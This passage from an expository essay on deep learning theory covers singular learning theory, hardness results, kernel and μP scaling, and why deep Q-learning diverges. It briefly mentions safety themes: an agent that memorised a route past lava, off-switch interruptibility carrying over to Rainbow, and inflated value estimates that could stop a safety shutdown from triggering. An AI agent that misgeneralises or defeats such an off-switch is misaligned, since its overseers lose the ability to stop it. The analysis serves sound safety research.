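None of this shows that training weights solutions by 2^(−L), or by anything close to it. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has identified a language in which the solutions that training favours are the ones with short programs. Compression gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

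Even if the hypothesis is right, the simplest program that fits the training data may not be the one the designers wanted. The agents that ran into lava when Leike and colleagues moved the bridge had trained on a single layout. On that layout, a fixed list of moves works as well as a rule for avoiding lava, and it is probably the shorter program.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures simplicity without choosing a programming language. It starts from the fact that many different parameter settings of a neural network can give the same function. For example, if a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·tanh(bx), should always output zero, then any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, whatever the value of the other parameter. The best settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point. Standard statistical theory does not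 apply here because it assumes a single best point with the loss rising like a bowl around it. Models that break this assumption are called *singular*.

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings and updates it on the data. Its central quantity is the *learning coefficient* λ. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks, so a small λ means that a comparatively large region of parameter space is almost optimal. With d parameters, an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum has λ = d/2, but in singular models λ can be much smaller. In the example above, d/2 is 1 and λ is 1/2.

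The probability of finding the best parameters in a given region depends on the region's *free energy*, which for n examples is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. Regions with lower free energy are more probable. For example, suppose one region has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.29 and λ = 50. The simpler region wins until there are about 43,000 examples, after which the more accurate one takes over. The theory therefore predicts that a learner can switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another as its data grow. Expected error on new data also depends on λ and not on the number of parameters: in the simplest case it exceeds the minimum by about λ/n.

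This gives a mathematical account of why a network with millions of parameters can behave like a much smaller model. But the theorems concern Bayesian learners with large amounts of data, while people train networks by gradient descent, which does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. Researchers can compute λ exactly only for small models and have to estimate it for large ones. In the terms used for belief propagation, the link to ordinary training is at best a limit of unknown accuracy, supported by some matched behaviour. Kosoy told Petillo that work on singular learning theory is much more closely connected with experiments than her own work is. That connection should help researchers find out how far the link holds.

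### Data from which no algorithm can learn

Kosoy's no-go theorems concern whether any algorithm can find a good network in a reasonable time, rather than whether a network that fits its training data will do well on new data. The usual proof uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Anyone can therefore generate as many training examples as they like by encrypting random bits, with the encrypted text as the input and the original bit as the label. For some encryption schemes, a small network with the secret key built into its parameters would predict every label correctly. But an algorithm that learned to predict the labels from the examples would have broken the encryption.

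*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) states one such result for networks with a single hidden layer. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reliably get its error below 25%, even when one of these networks has zero error. The algorithm may return any function, including a much larger network, so a more flexible model would not help.

The early hardness proofs used inputs such as encrypted text, and *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2017) notes that these inputs bore little resemblance to real datasets. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for more natural inputs, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, with a small amount of noise in the labels, again under a cryptographic assumption. According to *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023), even very strong assumptions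 about the parameters of the network that generates the labels do not make learning efficient if the inputs are unrestricted. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, gives evidence that neither well-behaved inputs nor well-behaved target functions are enough on their own for gradient methods to learn efficiently.

Real data are thought to have few underlying dimensions. Photographs of a face, for instance, vary with its angle and the lighting, and most combinations of pixels never occur. This is a common explanation of why real data are easy to learn from, but Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) proved in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* that few dimensions do not guarantee efficient learning, even if the surface on which the data lie curves only gently. Such a surface can still wind through exponentially many regions of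 the input space. Learning is efficient if the surface's volume is also limited, so that a manageable number of examples comes close to every point on it. But a learner can then look up the nearest example, so the theorem does not explain what neural networks do better than a lookup table. Kiani and colleagues think real data probably lie somewhere between the hard and the easy cases.

As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, these theorems show that any proof that training succeeds must assume something about the data, not that practical networks are unlearnable. They also count against the strongest version of the simple-program hypothesis. A decryption program with its key is short, so Solomonoff's learner would soon use it to predict the labels, but gradient descent cannot find it if the encryption is secure. Training can therefore at most favour simple programs that it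 can reach.

The analogy in premise 2 therefore has to hold between a network's learning algorithm together with its data and an idealised algorithm together with its data. Comparing their update rules is not enough, because the same rule succeeds on some data and fails on others, much as belief propagation worked on QMR-DT with random priors and failed with the real ones. Until someone describes the properties that make real data learnable, nobody can check whether a new kind of data has them.

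That would matter less if AI systems were used only on familiar data. But Kosoy argued to Petillo that an AI capable of defending people against dangerous AI would have to make plans far outside anything in its training data. She suspects that the missing property is quite general, because the same methods work on text, sound and images. She also suspects that it involves the way processes at different scales of space and time can be treated separately. She hopes to find what she calls a *frugal universal prior*, a set of assumptions broad enough to cover many kinds of phenomena but restrictive enough for an efficient algorithm to exploit. If she finds one, researchers could test whether deep networks succeed on the data it favours and fail elsewhere.

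## Linear networks, kernels and infinitely wide networks as models of deep learning

Compression bounds don't explain how training finds a compressible network. To study training, theorists simplify the network until they can solve the equations. An ordinary network's output depends nonlinearly on both its input and its parameters. Deep linear networks remove the nonlinearity in the input, and the neural tangent kernel removes the nonlinearity in the parameters. Another approach keeps both nonlinearities and lets the network's *width*, the number of units in each layer, grow to infinity. This approach has been the most useful in practice because it led to a way to choose a large model's learning rate by experimenting on a small one.

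### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with nothing nonlinear in between. The product of these matrices is a single matrix that computes the same function, so the extra layers do not let the network represent anything new, but they do change how it learns. Because its parameters multiply one another, its loss is not convex, and its training has long plateaus followed by sudden improvements, as often happens in real networks.

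In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the case of two matrices with one hidden layer between them. They split the task into *modes*, which are separate patterns linking inputs to outputs. Each mode has a strength s in the training data. In data about living things, for example, the difference between plants and animals might be a strong mode and the difference between robins and canaries a weak one.

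For a single mode, the network has one weight a leading into the hidden layer and one weight b leading out of it. It has learned the mode when the product u = ab equals s. If the loss is ½(s − ab)² and the training steps are small, gradient descent gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a and b are equal, then a² + b² = 2u, and so

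τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u is what the network still has to learn. The factor u makes learning slow at the start, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are close to zero. The mode therefore stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and then levels off at s. The time it takes to go from u₀ to u₁ is

t = (τ/2s) ln[ u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁)) ]

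Suppose one mode has s = 4, another has s = 1, and both start at 0.001. The strong mode reaches half its target at about 1.04τ and the weak one at about 3.45τ. At 1.61τ, the strong mode has reached 99% of its target and the weak one 2.4%. The ratio of learning times approaches 4 as the starting value shrinks. These stages are an effect of depth, since a network with a single matrix would learn both modes at the same relative speed.

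The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous. It also assumes that a equals b and that the starting weights line up with the modes, so that the modes do not interfere with one another. Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear networks with small random starting weights, which do not line up with the modes, and these networks still followed the predicted curves closely. A network with nonlinear hidden units also followed the curves closely on the same task, which had 32 uncorrelated input patterns and outputs with a tree-like structure, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this match is "likely to be problem dependent". Simon and colleagues cite several later studies in which nonlinear networks learned simpler functions before more complex ones. In the terms used for belief propagation,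 this is matched behaviour, because nobody has derived a real network's order of learning from the linear equation.

A less conspicuous result about linear networks has been proved to carry over to nonlinear ones. The two equations for a and b imply that a² − b² never changes during training. This is because of a symmetry, since doubling a and halving b leaves ab unchanged. Many nonlinear networks have a similar symmetry. They use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and doubling the weights into such a unit while halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Simon and colleagues recount that theorists used such symmetries to find similar quantities in nonlinear networks, which are conserved exactly for infinitely small training steps and approximately for real ones. Bartha's method would have picked out this result in advance, because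 the proof needs only a symmetry that the nonlinear network shares. The derivation of the mode equation uses linearity throughout, so it gives no comparable reason to expect the same curves in nonlinear networks.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel comes from a straight-line approximation to the network around its starting parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

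Here ∇f is the gradient of the output, not of the loss, with respect to the parameters. The approximation can still be a complicated function of x, but in θ it is only a weighted sum of fixed features, one for each parameter. With a squared-error loss, training it is therefore a convex problem, a large linear regression. Gradient descent with small steps changes the prediction for an input x at a rate proportional to

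−Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),  where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ and their correct outputs yᵢ. The function K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction for another, so a step that reduces the error on one input also adjusts the predictions for inputs that are similar according to K. In the approximation, K stays the same throughout training, which makes the equations solvable. Their solution is *kernel regression*, which predicts from similar examples much as Wilson's Gaussian process does.

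The approximation is accurate if the parameters barely move, which still allows a very wide network to learn a great deal. In a network with one hidden layer of n units, let the output be (1/√n) Σ vᵢhᵢ(x), where hᵢ is the activity of unit i and vᵢ is its outgoing weight. At the start, the n terms have random signs and add up to roughly √n, so dividing by √n gives an output of about 1. If training then moves every vᵢ by 1/√n in the helpful direction, each move changes the output by about 1/n, and together they change it by about 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by only about 1% of its typical size, but the output changes by about as much as its starting size. As n grows, the movement of each weight shrinks towards zero and K becomes constant.

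According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can use the kernel model to calculate the average test error for any target function from the kernel and the structure of the data. The model also shows how a network's architecture makes some functions easier to learn than others, and it reproduces double descent. Some recent evidence suggests that language models stay close to the kernel regime during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task.

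The kernel model's main failure is that it has no *feature learning*, meaning change in a network's internal representations during training. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. The numbers for American cities and states stayed essentially random in the kernel limit, but the cities separated from the states in a limit with feature learning. The kernel model also tends to overestimate how many examples a network needs. If the right answer depends on only a few directions in the input, a real network can learn those directions, and theorists have proved that some nonlinear networks then need fewer examples than kernel methods. Because the kernel model's loss is convex, it also can't explain why gradient descent succeeds on non-convex losses.

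### Dividing by the width

The kernel limit results from dividing the output by √n. If we divide by n instead, moving each weight by 1/√n changes the output by only about 1/√n, or 0.01 with 10,000 units. To change the output by about 1, training has to move each weight by about 1, which is the size of the weight itself. This requires a learning rate that increases with the width. The hidden features then change substantially however wide the network is. The starting output shrinks to zero as the network widens, but this does little harm because training can still make it grow.

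Yang and Hu proved that, for a broad family of scaling rules, if training neither blows up nor stalls over a fixed number of steps, the infinitely wide network either learns features or is a kernel method, but not both. The standard scaling, the default in common software, gives a kernel method because its largest usable learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/width. Networks of finite width do learn features with the standard scaling, which doesn't contradict the theorem because it concerns only the infinite-width limit.

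*Tensor Programs V* (2022), a sequel to Yang and Hu's paper, points out that the two scalings can give exactly the same network at any one chosen width. They differ only in how the settings change as the network gets wider. One real network can therefore belong to two sequences, one approaching a kernel method and the other a feature learner. This makes it harder to argue from a limit, because we can't tell which limit a network resembles just from knowing that it is wide.

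How far a network's weights move during training has to be measured. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 hidden units learned to imitate a smaller one. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions that the smaller network used. When the output was multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Both runs had the same width, so a theorist who looked only at width and loss could have chosen the wrong idealised model for either.

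### Carrying learning rates from small models to large ones

Yang and Hu used their analysis to design the *maximal update parametrisation* (μP). It sets each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that training changes every layer as much as possible without becoming unstable, whatever the network's width.

*Tensor Programs V* uses a simple problem to explain why μP should keep the best learning rate constant as networks get wider. Suppose we add up n independent random numbers with an average of zero and want to multiply the sum by a constant c so that the result has some ideal size. The sum typically grows like √n, so the best c shrinks as n grows. If we write c = α/√n and tune α instead, the best α converges as n grows, so we can find it with a small n and reuse it with a large one. Tuning the learning rate is like tuning c under the standard scaling and like tuning α under μP.

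The first tests supported this. In a small image classifier, widening the layers from 256 units to 8,192 shifted the best learning rate roughly tenfold under the standard scaling, but under μP it stayed the same. In the largest test, the researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The resulting model outperformed the published figures for the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that later work extended the tests to 10 billion parameters. Many developers who publish their training methods have adopted variants of μP.

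Tests from 2025 and 2026 show the method is useful but has limits the original theory did not identify. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that μP helps mainly early in training, and that longer runs also require changes to weight decay, the penalty on large parameters. In a modified version of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) found that learning rates did not transfer at all until the researchers worked out a new scaling, which made transfer almost perfect. The same paper notes that researchers still disagree about whether learning rates transfer between networks of different depths.

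Practitioners were already using learning rate transfer when a proof appeared. Soufiane Hayou's *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant as width grows under μP, but not under the standard scaling. The proof covers only deep linear networks whose input and output layers stay fixed. Researchers have proposed two rather different explanations for learning rate transfer in the networks people use.

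*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) starts from an assumption in the derivation of μP about how much a weight update changes a layer's output. A layer's initial weights are random and barely align with its inputs, whereas an update computed from those inputs aligns with them well. A small relative change in the weights therefore causes a large relative change in the output. The derivation assumes that this amplification grows with the square root of the width, so a layer 16 times as wide should get relative updates a quarter of the size.

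When Kosson and colleagues measured the amplification in language models of up to about a billion parameters, it soon fell to around 1 at every width. From then on, updates a quarter of the size were too small. Learning rates still transferred if the product of learning rate and weight decay was the same at every width, because this gradually brought the relative updates back to the same size. Kosson and colleagues conclude that weight decay is mainly responsible for the transfer, and that μP mainly provides a gentler start. In some of their runs, they replaced μP's scaling with a slower initial increase in the learning rate and got similar transfer, though μP remained slightly more stable at high learning rates. They suggest that the assumption fails partly because the theory applies to layers much wider than the batch of data used at each step, whereas their batches held about a million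 tokens and their layers had at most 6,144 inputs.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, compared μP with a version of the standard scaling that differs from it in four ways, and tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from the learning rate of the embedding layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers. Raising this rate in the standard scaling made it about as good as μP, and lowering it in μP brought back the instabilities of the standard scaling. They also found that some stable combinations transferred well without weight decay, and that weight decay could not fix an unstable one.

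These explanations conflict less than they seem to. Kalra and Barkeshli's standard scaling already divides the learning rate by the width in every layer, so their experiments do not test the part of μP that Kosson and colleagues studied. The two groups disagree about how much weight decay matters, and neither set of experiments settles the question, because both stopped at about a billion parameters and Kalra and Barkeshli ran each configuration only once. But both groups agree that the assumptions behind μP fail in practice. Kalra and Barkeshli add that the theory holds the number of training steps fixed as width grows, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer.

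The theory still deserves credit because it led people to scale each layer's learning rate separately, and it requires the high learning rate for the embedding layer. Someone who only wants a good learning rate can check the recommendation by training models of several sizes, without knowing why it works. But an argument from analogy depends on why it works, because a proof's assumptions indicate where a result will hold only if the result holds for the reason given in the proof. Nothing in the derivation of μP indicated that long training runs would need a different weight decay, just as nothing in Pearl's proof indicated that the priors in QMR-DT would cause problems.

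### The dispute over "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues see these models as early parts of a *learning mechanics*, a theory of training that would resemble physics. They expect theorists to predict aggregate quantities, such as the loss, without following each parameter, just as physicists derive the gas laws by imagining infinitely many particles. They say many theorists already treat real networks as rough approximations to infinitely large ones. They call this belief the *Discretization Hypothesis*, and note that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. It would be false if finite size gave networks a general benefit they could not get any other way. They count μP among the successes of learning mechanics, but accept that the theory behind μP "does not fully account for its empirical effectiveness".

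In April 2026, LawrenceC replied in *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI alignment research. LawrenceC accepts that there may be some theory of deep learning, but finds the case for its usefulness and breadth weaker. LawrenceC argues that the research has so far mostly explained what people already knew and has had little practical benefit, with the notable exception of μP, and that even μP could have come from experiments or simple toy models.

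Simple models can explain much of μP. In a linear network with n hidden units and the standard scaling, a single training step adds the sum of the squares of n weights to the output, so the output grows with the width unless the starting weights and learning rates compensate. A toy model solvable in a few lines thus provided useful guidance for models with billions of parameters, which strengthens the case for analogy but weakens the case for the elaborate mathematics of infinite width.

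The low practical yield is a more serious problem. If μP is the main success in a large field, we can't assume that the next result about a solvable model will carry over to practice. Simon and colleagues answer similar objections by saying that theories of small parts of deep learning are already useful, and they also cite new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. In the discussion below the review, one commenter argued that the failure of such sophisticated theory to connect with leading models suggests that the missing explanation is in the data. LawrenceC answered that the experiments with random labels had already shown this in 2016, and that a toy model of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, had been more productive than all of deep learning theory. According to a comment under *The paper that killed deep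 learning theory*, LawrenceC later became "(slightly) more positive" after reading more of the work on infinitely wide networks that learn features.

The review's other objection is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit one. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They leave that task to mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal workings of trained networks, and hope to use their theory to test that field's assumptions. More accurate predictions of the loss would not remove this limitation. In the lava gridworld, an agent that had memorised a safe route and one that had learned to avoid lava could have identical training curves.

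## From tabular Q-learning to deep Q-networks

The models in the last section describe networks that train on fixed examples. In Q-learning, the agent trains on targets computed partly from its own estimates, so an error in one estimate can spread to others or feed back on itself. When every estimate has its own entry in a table, these errors provably die out. Deep Q-learning, Kosoy's example of design by analogy, uses the same update rule but replaces the table with a neural network.

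### The theorem for tables

Let Q(s, a) be the table's estimate of the value of action a in state s. When the agent takes that action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes the entry as follows:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) ]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount on later rewards, and max Q(s′, ·) is the largest entry for the new state. The quantity in square brackets is the *target*, and the update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards it.

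Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges to the correct value with probability 1 under certain conditions. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and what happens next must depend only on the current state and action. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, .... The infinite sum lets an estimate move as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for random variation to average out.

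The simplest argument for why this works appears in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993). Suppose no entry in the table is wrong by more than e. Then the largest entry for s′ is also wrong by at most e, and discounting reduces this to γe. If we ignore chance variation in rewards and next states, the updated entry is wrong by at most (1 − α)e + αγe. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, this is 0.99e. Once the agent has updated every entry at least once, the largest error in the table has shrunk by at least 1%, and the same argument applies again. An operation that shrinks errors in this way is a *contraction*.

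The argument does not depend on the order in which the agent visits the states, but it requires that updating one entry leaves all the others unchanged. Watkins and Dayan noted that their theorem assumed a look-up table, and that Watkins had shown in 1989 that Q-learning might not converge correctly with other representations.

### Two states that share a parameter

Few practical problems fit in a table. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, point out that the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. The alternative is *function approximation*, which estimates all the values with one shared set of parameters θ. The update becomes

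θ ← θ + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·; θ) − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

If the parameters are the entries of a table, this is the same rule as before. Otherwise, a step that corrects the value of one state also changes the values of others, possibly including the state whose value was used to compute the target.

A two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows what can go wrong. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) work through it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. A single parameter w determines both values: the first state has value w and the second has value 2w. The first state leads to the second, and all rewards are zero, so the correct answer is w = 0. If the agent updates only the first state, its target is γ · 2w and the update is

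w ← w + α(2γw − w) = [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1.8w and each update multiplies w by 1.08. The target grows in proportion to w, so the gap between them widens with each update. After 100 updates, w has grown about 2,200-fold.

With a table, the error would stay bounded. If the entries started at 1 and 2 and the agent updated only the first, that entry would rise to 1.8 and stop. The value 1.8 is wrong because the agent has never corrected the second entry.

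Updating the second state would also help in the shared version. That state usually leads back to itself, so its target, 1.8w, is below its estimate, 2w, and an update multiplies w by about 0.96. One such update for each update of the first state is too few to cancel the growth, but two are enough. An agent that updated the states as often as it visited them would mostly update the second state, and w would shrink to zero.

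Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general version of this for learners that predict the value of a fixed policy. The estimates converge if they are weighted sums of fixed features and the learner updates states in proportion to how often they occur. They can diverge if the learner updates states in other proportions. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also give an example of a nonlinear approximator that diverges. They call it "a warning rather than a ban" because it was contrived and they did not know whether neural networks could behave the same way.

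In their 2018 textbook, Sutton and Barto use the term *deadly triad* for the dangerous combination of function approximation, *bootstrapping* (using one estimate in the target for another) and *off-policy learning* (learning about one policy from data that a different policy produced). Q-learning is off-policy because its target is calculated as if the agent will take the best next action, whatever it actually does. In Orseau and Armstrong's theorem, this feature makes tabular Q-learning safely interruptible, which is the property people wanted for off-switches, but it can also make learning unstable once a network replaces the table.

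### What deep Q-networks added

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the screen of an Atari game as input and estimates the value of each available action. It combined Q-learning with *experience replay*, which stores past transitions and trains the network on random samples of them. A 2015 version added a *target network*, a copy of the network that supplies the training targets. This copy stays fixed for thousands of steps, then receives the current parameters.

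The tabular theory gives no reason to worry about replay. Watkins and Dayan's theorem does not require the agent's experiences to be in sequence. The two even suggested that an agent could reuse remembered experiences, though this would bias it towards the particular sample it had seen. The linear theory does give reason to worry, because a replay memory holds data from many old policies and so makes learning more off-policy. Anyone predicting in 2013 whether replay was safe would first have had to decide which idealised algorithm a deep network resembled.

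The target network slows the feedback in the two-state example. Suppose the agent again updates only the first state, but copies the parameter to the target only once every 100 updates. Between copies, the target stays at 1.8 times the old w, and w settles there. So w grows 1.8-fold in 100 updates instead of 2,200-fold, and takes about 1,300 updates to grow 2,000-fold, but it still diverges. DQN kept all three members of the triad, and there was no proof that its additions would prevent divergence, but it learned to play many Atari games.

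### Testing the triad on Atari

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to know why DQN works and when it becomes unstable. They trained 336 variants on each of 57 Atari games, three times each, which made more than 57,000 runs in all. The variants combined four kinds of target, four network sizes, three degrees of bootstrapping and seven ways of sampling from the replay memory. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, which is too short for the best scores but long enough to study stability. Rewards were between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so all true values had to lie between −100 and 100, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. They called it *soft divergence* when an estimate went outside this range.

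The estimates did not grow without limit in any run. They often rose above a million early in training and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues got similar behaviour from the two-state example by adding one learnable parameter u, so that the values became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The values grew at first, as in the original, but then went to zero. The original example shows how estimates can start to diverge, but one extra parameter was enough to change the outcome.

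Soft divergence was common and depended strongly on the target. In plain Q-learning, which takes its targets from the network it is training, value estimates exceeded the possible range in 61% of runs. One cause is overestimation, since the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. *Double Q-learning* reduces this by choosing the next action with one network and valuing it with another. Van Hasselt and colleagues also tried an inverse version, in which the target network chooses the action and the network in training values it. This version corrects for overestimation but lacks a stable target, and it soft-diverged in 33% of runs. The two variants that took their values from the target network were the most stable, and ordinary double Q-learning soft-diverged in about 10% of runs. The 61% figure therefore applies to Q-learning with replay but without a target network, not to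 DQN as published in 2015.

Two other predictions from the analysis of the triad held. Soft divergence was less common when the agent bootstrapped less, by adding up several real rewards before relying on an estimate. With plain Q-learning, 94% of runs soft-diverged when the agent used one reward, but only 21% did when it used ten. Soft divergence was more common when the agent favoured transitions with large errors, which moves the data further from what its policy would produce. This raised the rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning, and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning.

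With plain Q-learning, larger networks soft-diverged more often than small ones, in 67% of runs compared with 53%. With double Q-learning, size made little difference. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable. A table never diverges because it stores each value independently, and they guessed that larger, more flexible networks would behave more like a table.

Instability also did not always mean poor play. Runs with impossible estimates usually scored badly, but the larger networks scored best despite their instability. Some plain Q-learning agents played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, because they still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The best of the 336 settings combined the plain Q-learning target with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling from memory.

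### Why a bigger network is not more like a table

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, offer an analysis that may explain the failed prediction. For small steps, they show that one update changes the full list of estimates Q to approximately

Q + αKD(T − Q)

where T is the list of targets and D records how often each pair of state and action appears in the training data. K is the neural tangent kernel from the last section, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the estimate for another. In a table, K has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and the update is a contraction if the data include every pair and the learning rate is small enough.

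Achiam and colleagues also give a condition under which the update is still a contraction when K is constant but not diagonal. With a discount of 0.99, the combined influence of all other pairs on one pair's estimate, weighted by how often they appear, must be at most about 0.5% of the influence of that pair's own updates. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A neural network is very unlikely to meet it, because networks generalise from one state to similar ones and are useful for that reason.

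The guess about size relied on the wrong similarity to a table. A larger network can represent more of the functions that a table can, but stability depends on how much a training step on one state changes the values of other states. Even a very wide network does not become a table in this respect, because the entries of K that connect different states do not go to zero in the kernel limit. Van Hasselt and colleagues' largest networks had only 512 units in their final hidden layer, so this explanation of their result is plausible but unproven.

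Achiam and colleagues tested the idea by building an algorithm that makes the update more like a table's. For each batch of data, it measures K and cancels the interference between the batch's members. On standard simulated robotics tasks, it was stable without a target network and scored near or above the best existing methods, though each step took a lot of computation. The comparison with a table was useful once they applied it to interference instead of size.

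### Proofs that came later

In 2019, Achiam and colleagues wrote that standard deep Q-learning had no known convergence guarantee. Theorists have since proved convergence for several modified or simplified versions of DQN.

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, combined a target network with a penalty on large parameters. While the target is fixed, the learner solves an ordinary regression problem, and the penalty keeps the solution from changing as much as the target does. In the two-state example, with a penalty of strength η, w settles at 1.8/(1 + η) times its old value between copies, so it shrinks if η is greater than 0.8. The penalty also pulls every estimate towards zero. This does no harm in the example, where zero is the right answer, but in general it biases the solution the algorithm converges to.

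Zhang, Yao and Whiteson's theorem for Q-learning assumes a finite environment and estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features. The features must be small enough, the target network must change ever more slowly relative to the main one, and the algorithm must cap the size of the target's parameters. Any policy the agent follows while learning must keep visiting every state and action, which again excludes environments with traps. They left neural networks to future work. In experiments on a small environment that Leemon Baird designed in 1995 to make such algorithms diverge, their method converged even without the penalty, so the theorem may assume more than is necessary.

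*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to neural networks using *layer normalisation*, which rescales the activities in a layer so that they have a standard average and spread for every input. A simplified version of the two-state example suggests why this helps. The trouble there arose because the second state's feature was twice as large as the first's. If we rescale both features to 1, the target for the first state becomes 0.9w instead of 1.8w, and each update shrinks w by 1%. In a real network, the rescaled features can still differ in direction, which leaves some instability, but a penalty on the parameters removes it.

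Gallici and colleagues proved that this combination converges without replay or a target network, even when learning is off-policy. The network in the proof has one hidden layer, smooth activation functions and bounded parameters, and the learning rate must decrease over time. The layer must also be wider than some finite but unspecified threshold. The estimates can still converge to incorrect values, because the updates can cancel out there.

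The theory led to a practical algorithm, PQN, which replaces the replay memory with fresh data from many copies of the environment running in parallel. PQN matched the median Atari score of Rainbow, the extended form of DQN from the off-switch experiment, in about one-fiftieth of the training time. In every task tested except Baird's environment, layer normalisation stabilised training without the penalty that the proof requires. These results showed that two components DQN's designers had added for stability could be replaced.

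Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, returned to fixed features and studied what a target network can achieve without penalties or caps. Each policy gives a matrix that describes how the errors change from one target copy to the next. If no sequence of these matrices can make errors grow in the long run, the algorithm converges without the bias that a penalty introduces. The limit solves the learning equations within what the features can represent, but may still differ from the true values. The theorem also requires features that do not duplicate one another, data that cover every state and action, and a learning rate below an explicit bound.

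The condition on the matrices is hard to check. With two actions and 100 states there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, and the matrices depend on transition probabilities that a learner does not usually know. The condition also fails for the two-state example if the agent updates both states equally often with a discount of 0.9, however long the agent waits between copies. Lee shows that waiting longer can remove a guarantee that ordinary linear Q-learning has. Practitioners had good reason to think target networks help, but there is no theorem showing that they always do.

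### What carried over from the table

DQN's update rule came from the analogy with tabular Q-learning, and the tabular convergence theorem gave some support for reusing old experience. The most accurate predictions about stability came from studying how the theorem's proof fails with function approximation. The analysis of the triad correctly implied that a separate target network and longer returns would help, and that more selective sampling would hurt. It could not be used to predict how often estimates would leave the possible range, or that they would usually recover.

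The theorem's conclusion, that the estimates converge to the correct values, did not carry over. Later proofs do not restore it, because they cover simplified or modified algorithms and allow the estimates to settle on wrong values. Interruptibility did carry over to Rainbow, which keeps the form of the target that interruptibility depends on but gives up the separate table entries that convergence depends on. Anyone who had worked through both proofs beforehand, as Bartha recommends, could have seen that interruptibility was more likely to carry over.

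Whether an agent's estimates must be accurate or only rank actions correctly depends on how people use the agent. The agents whose estimates were around 1,000, at least ten times too high, could still choose reasonable actions because only the ranking mattered. But if a designer had added a safety mechanism that stopped the agent whenever its expected reward fell below 50, the same error could have kept the mechanism from ever triggering.

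## From bandit theory to AlphaGo Zero's tree search

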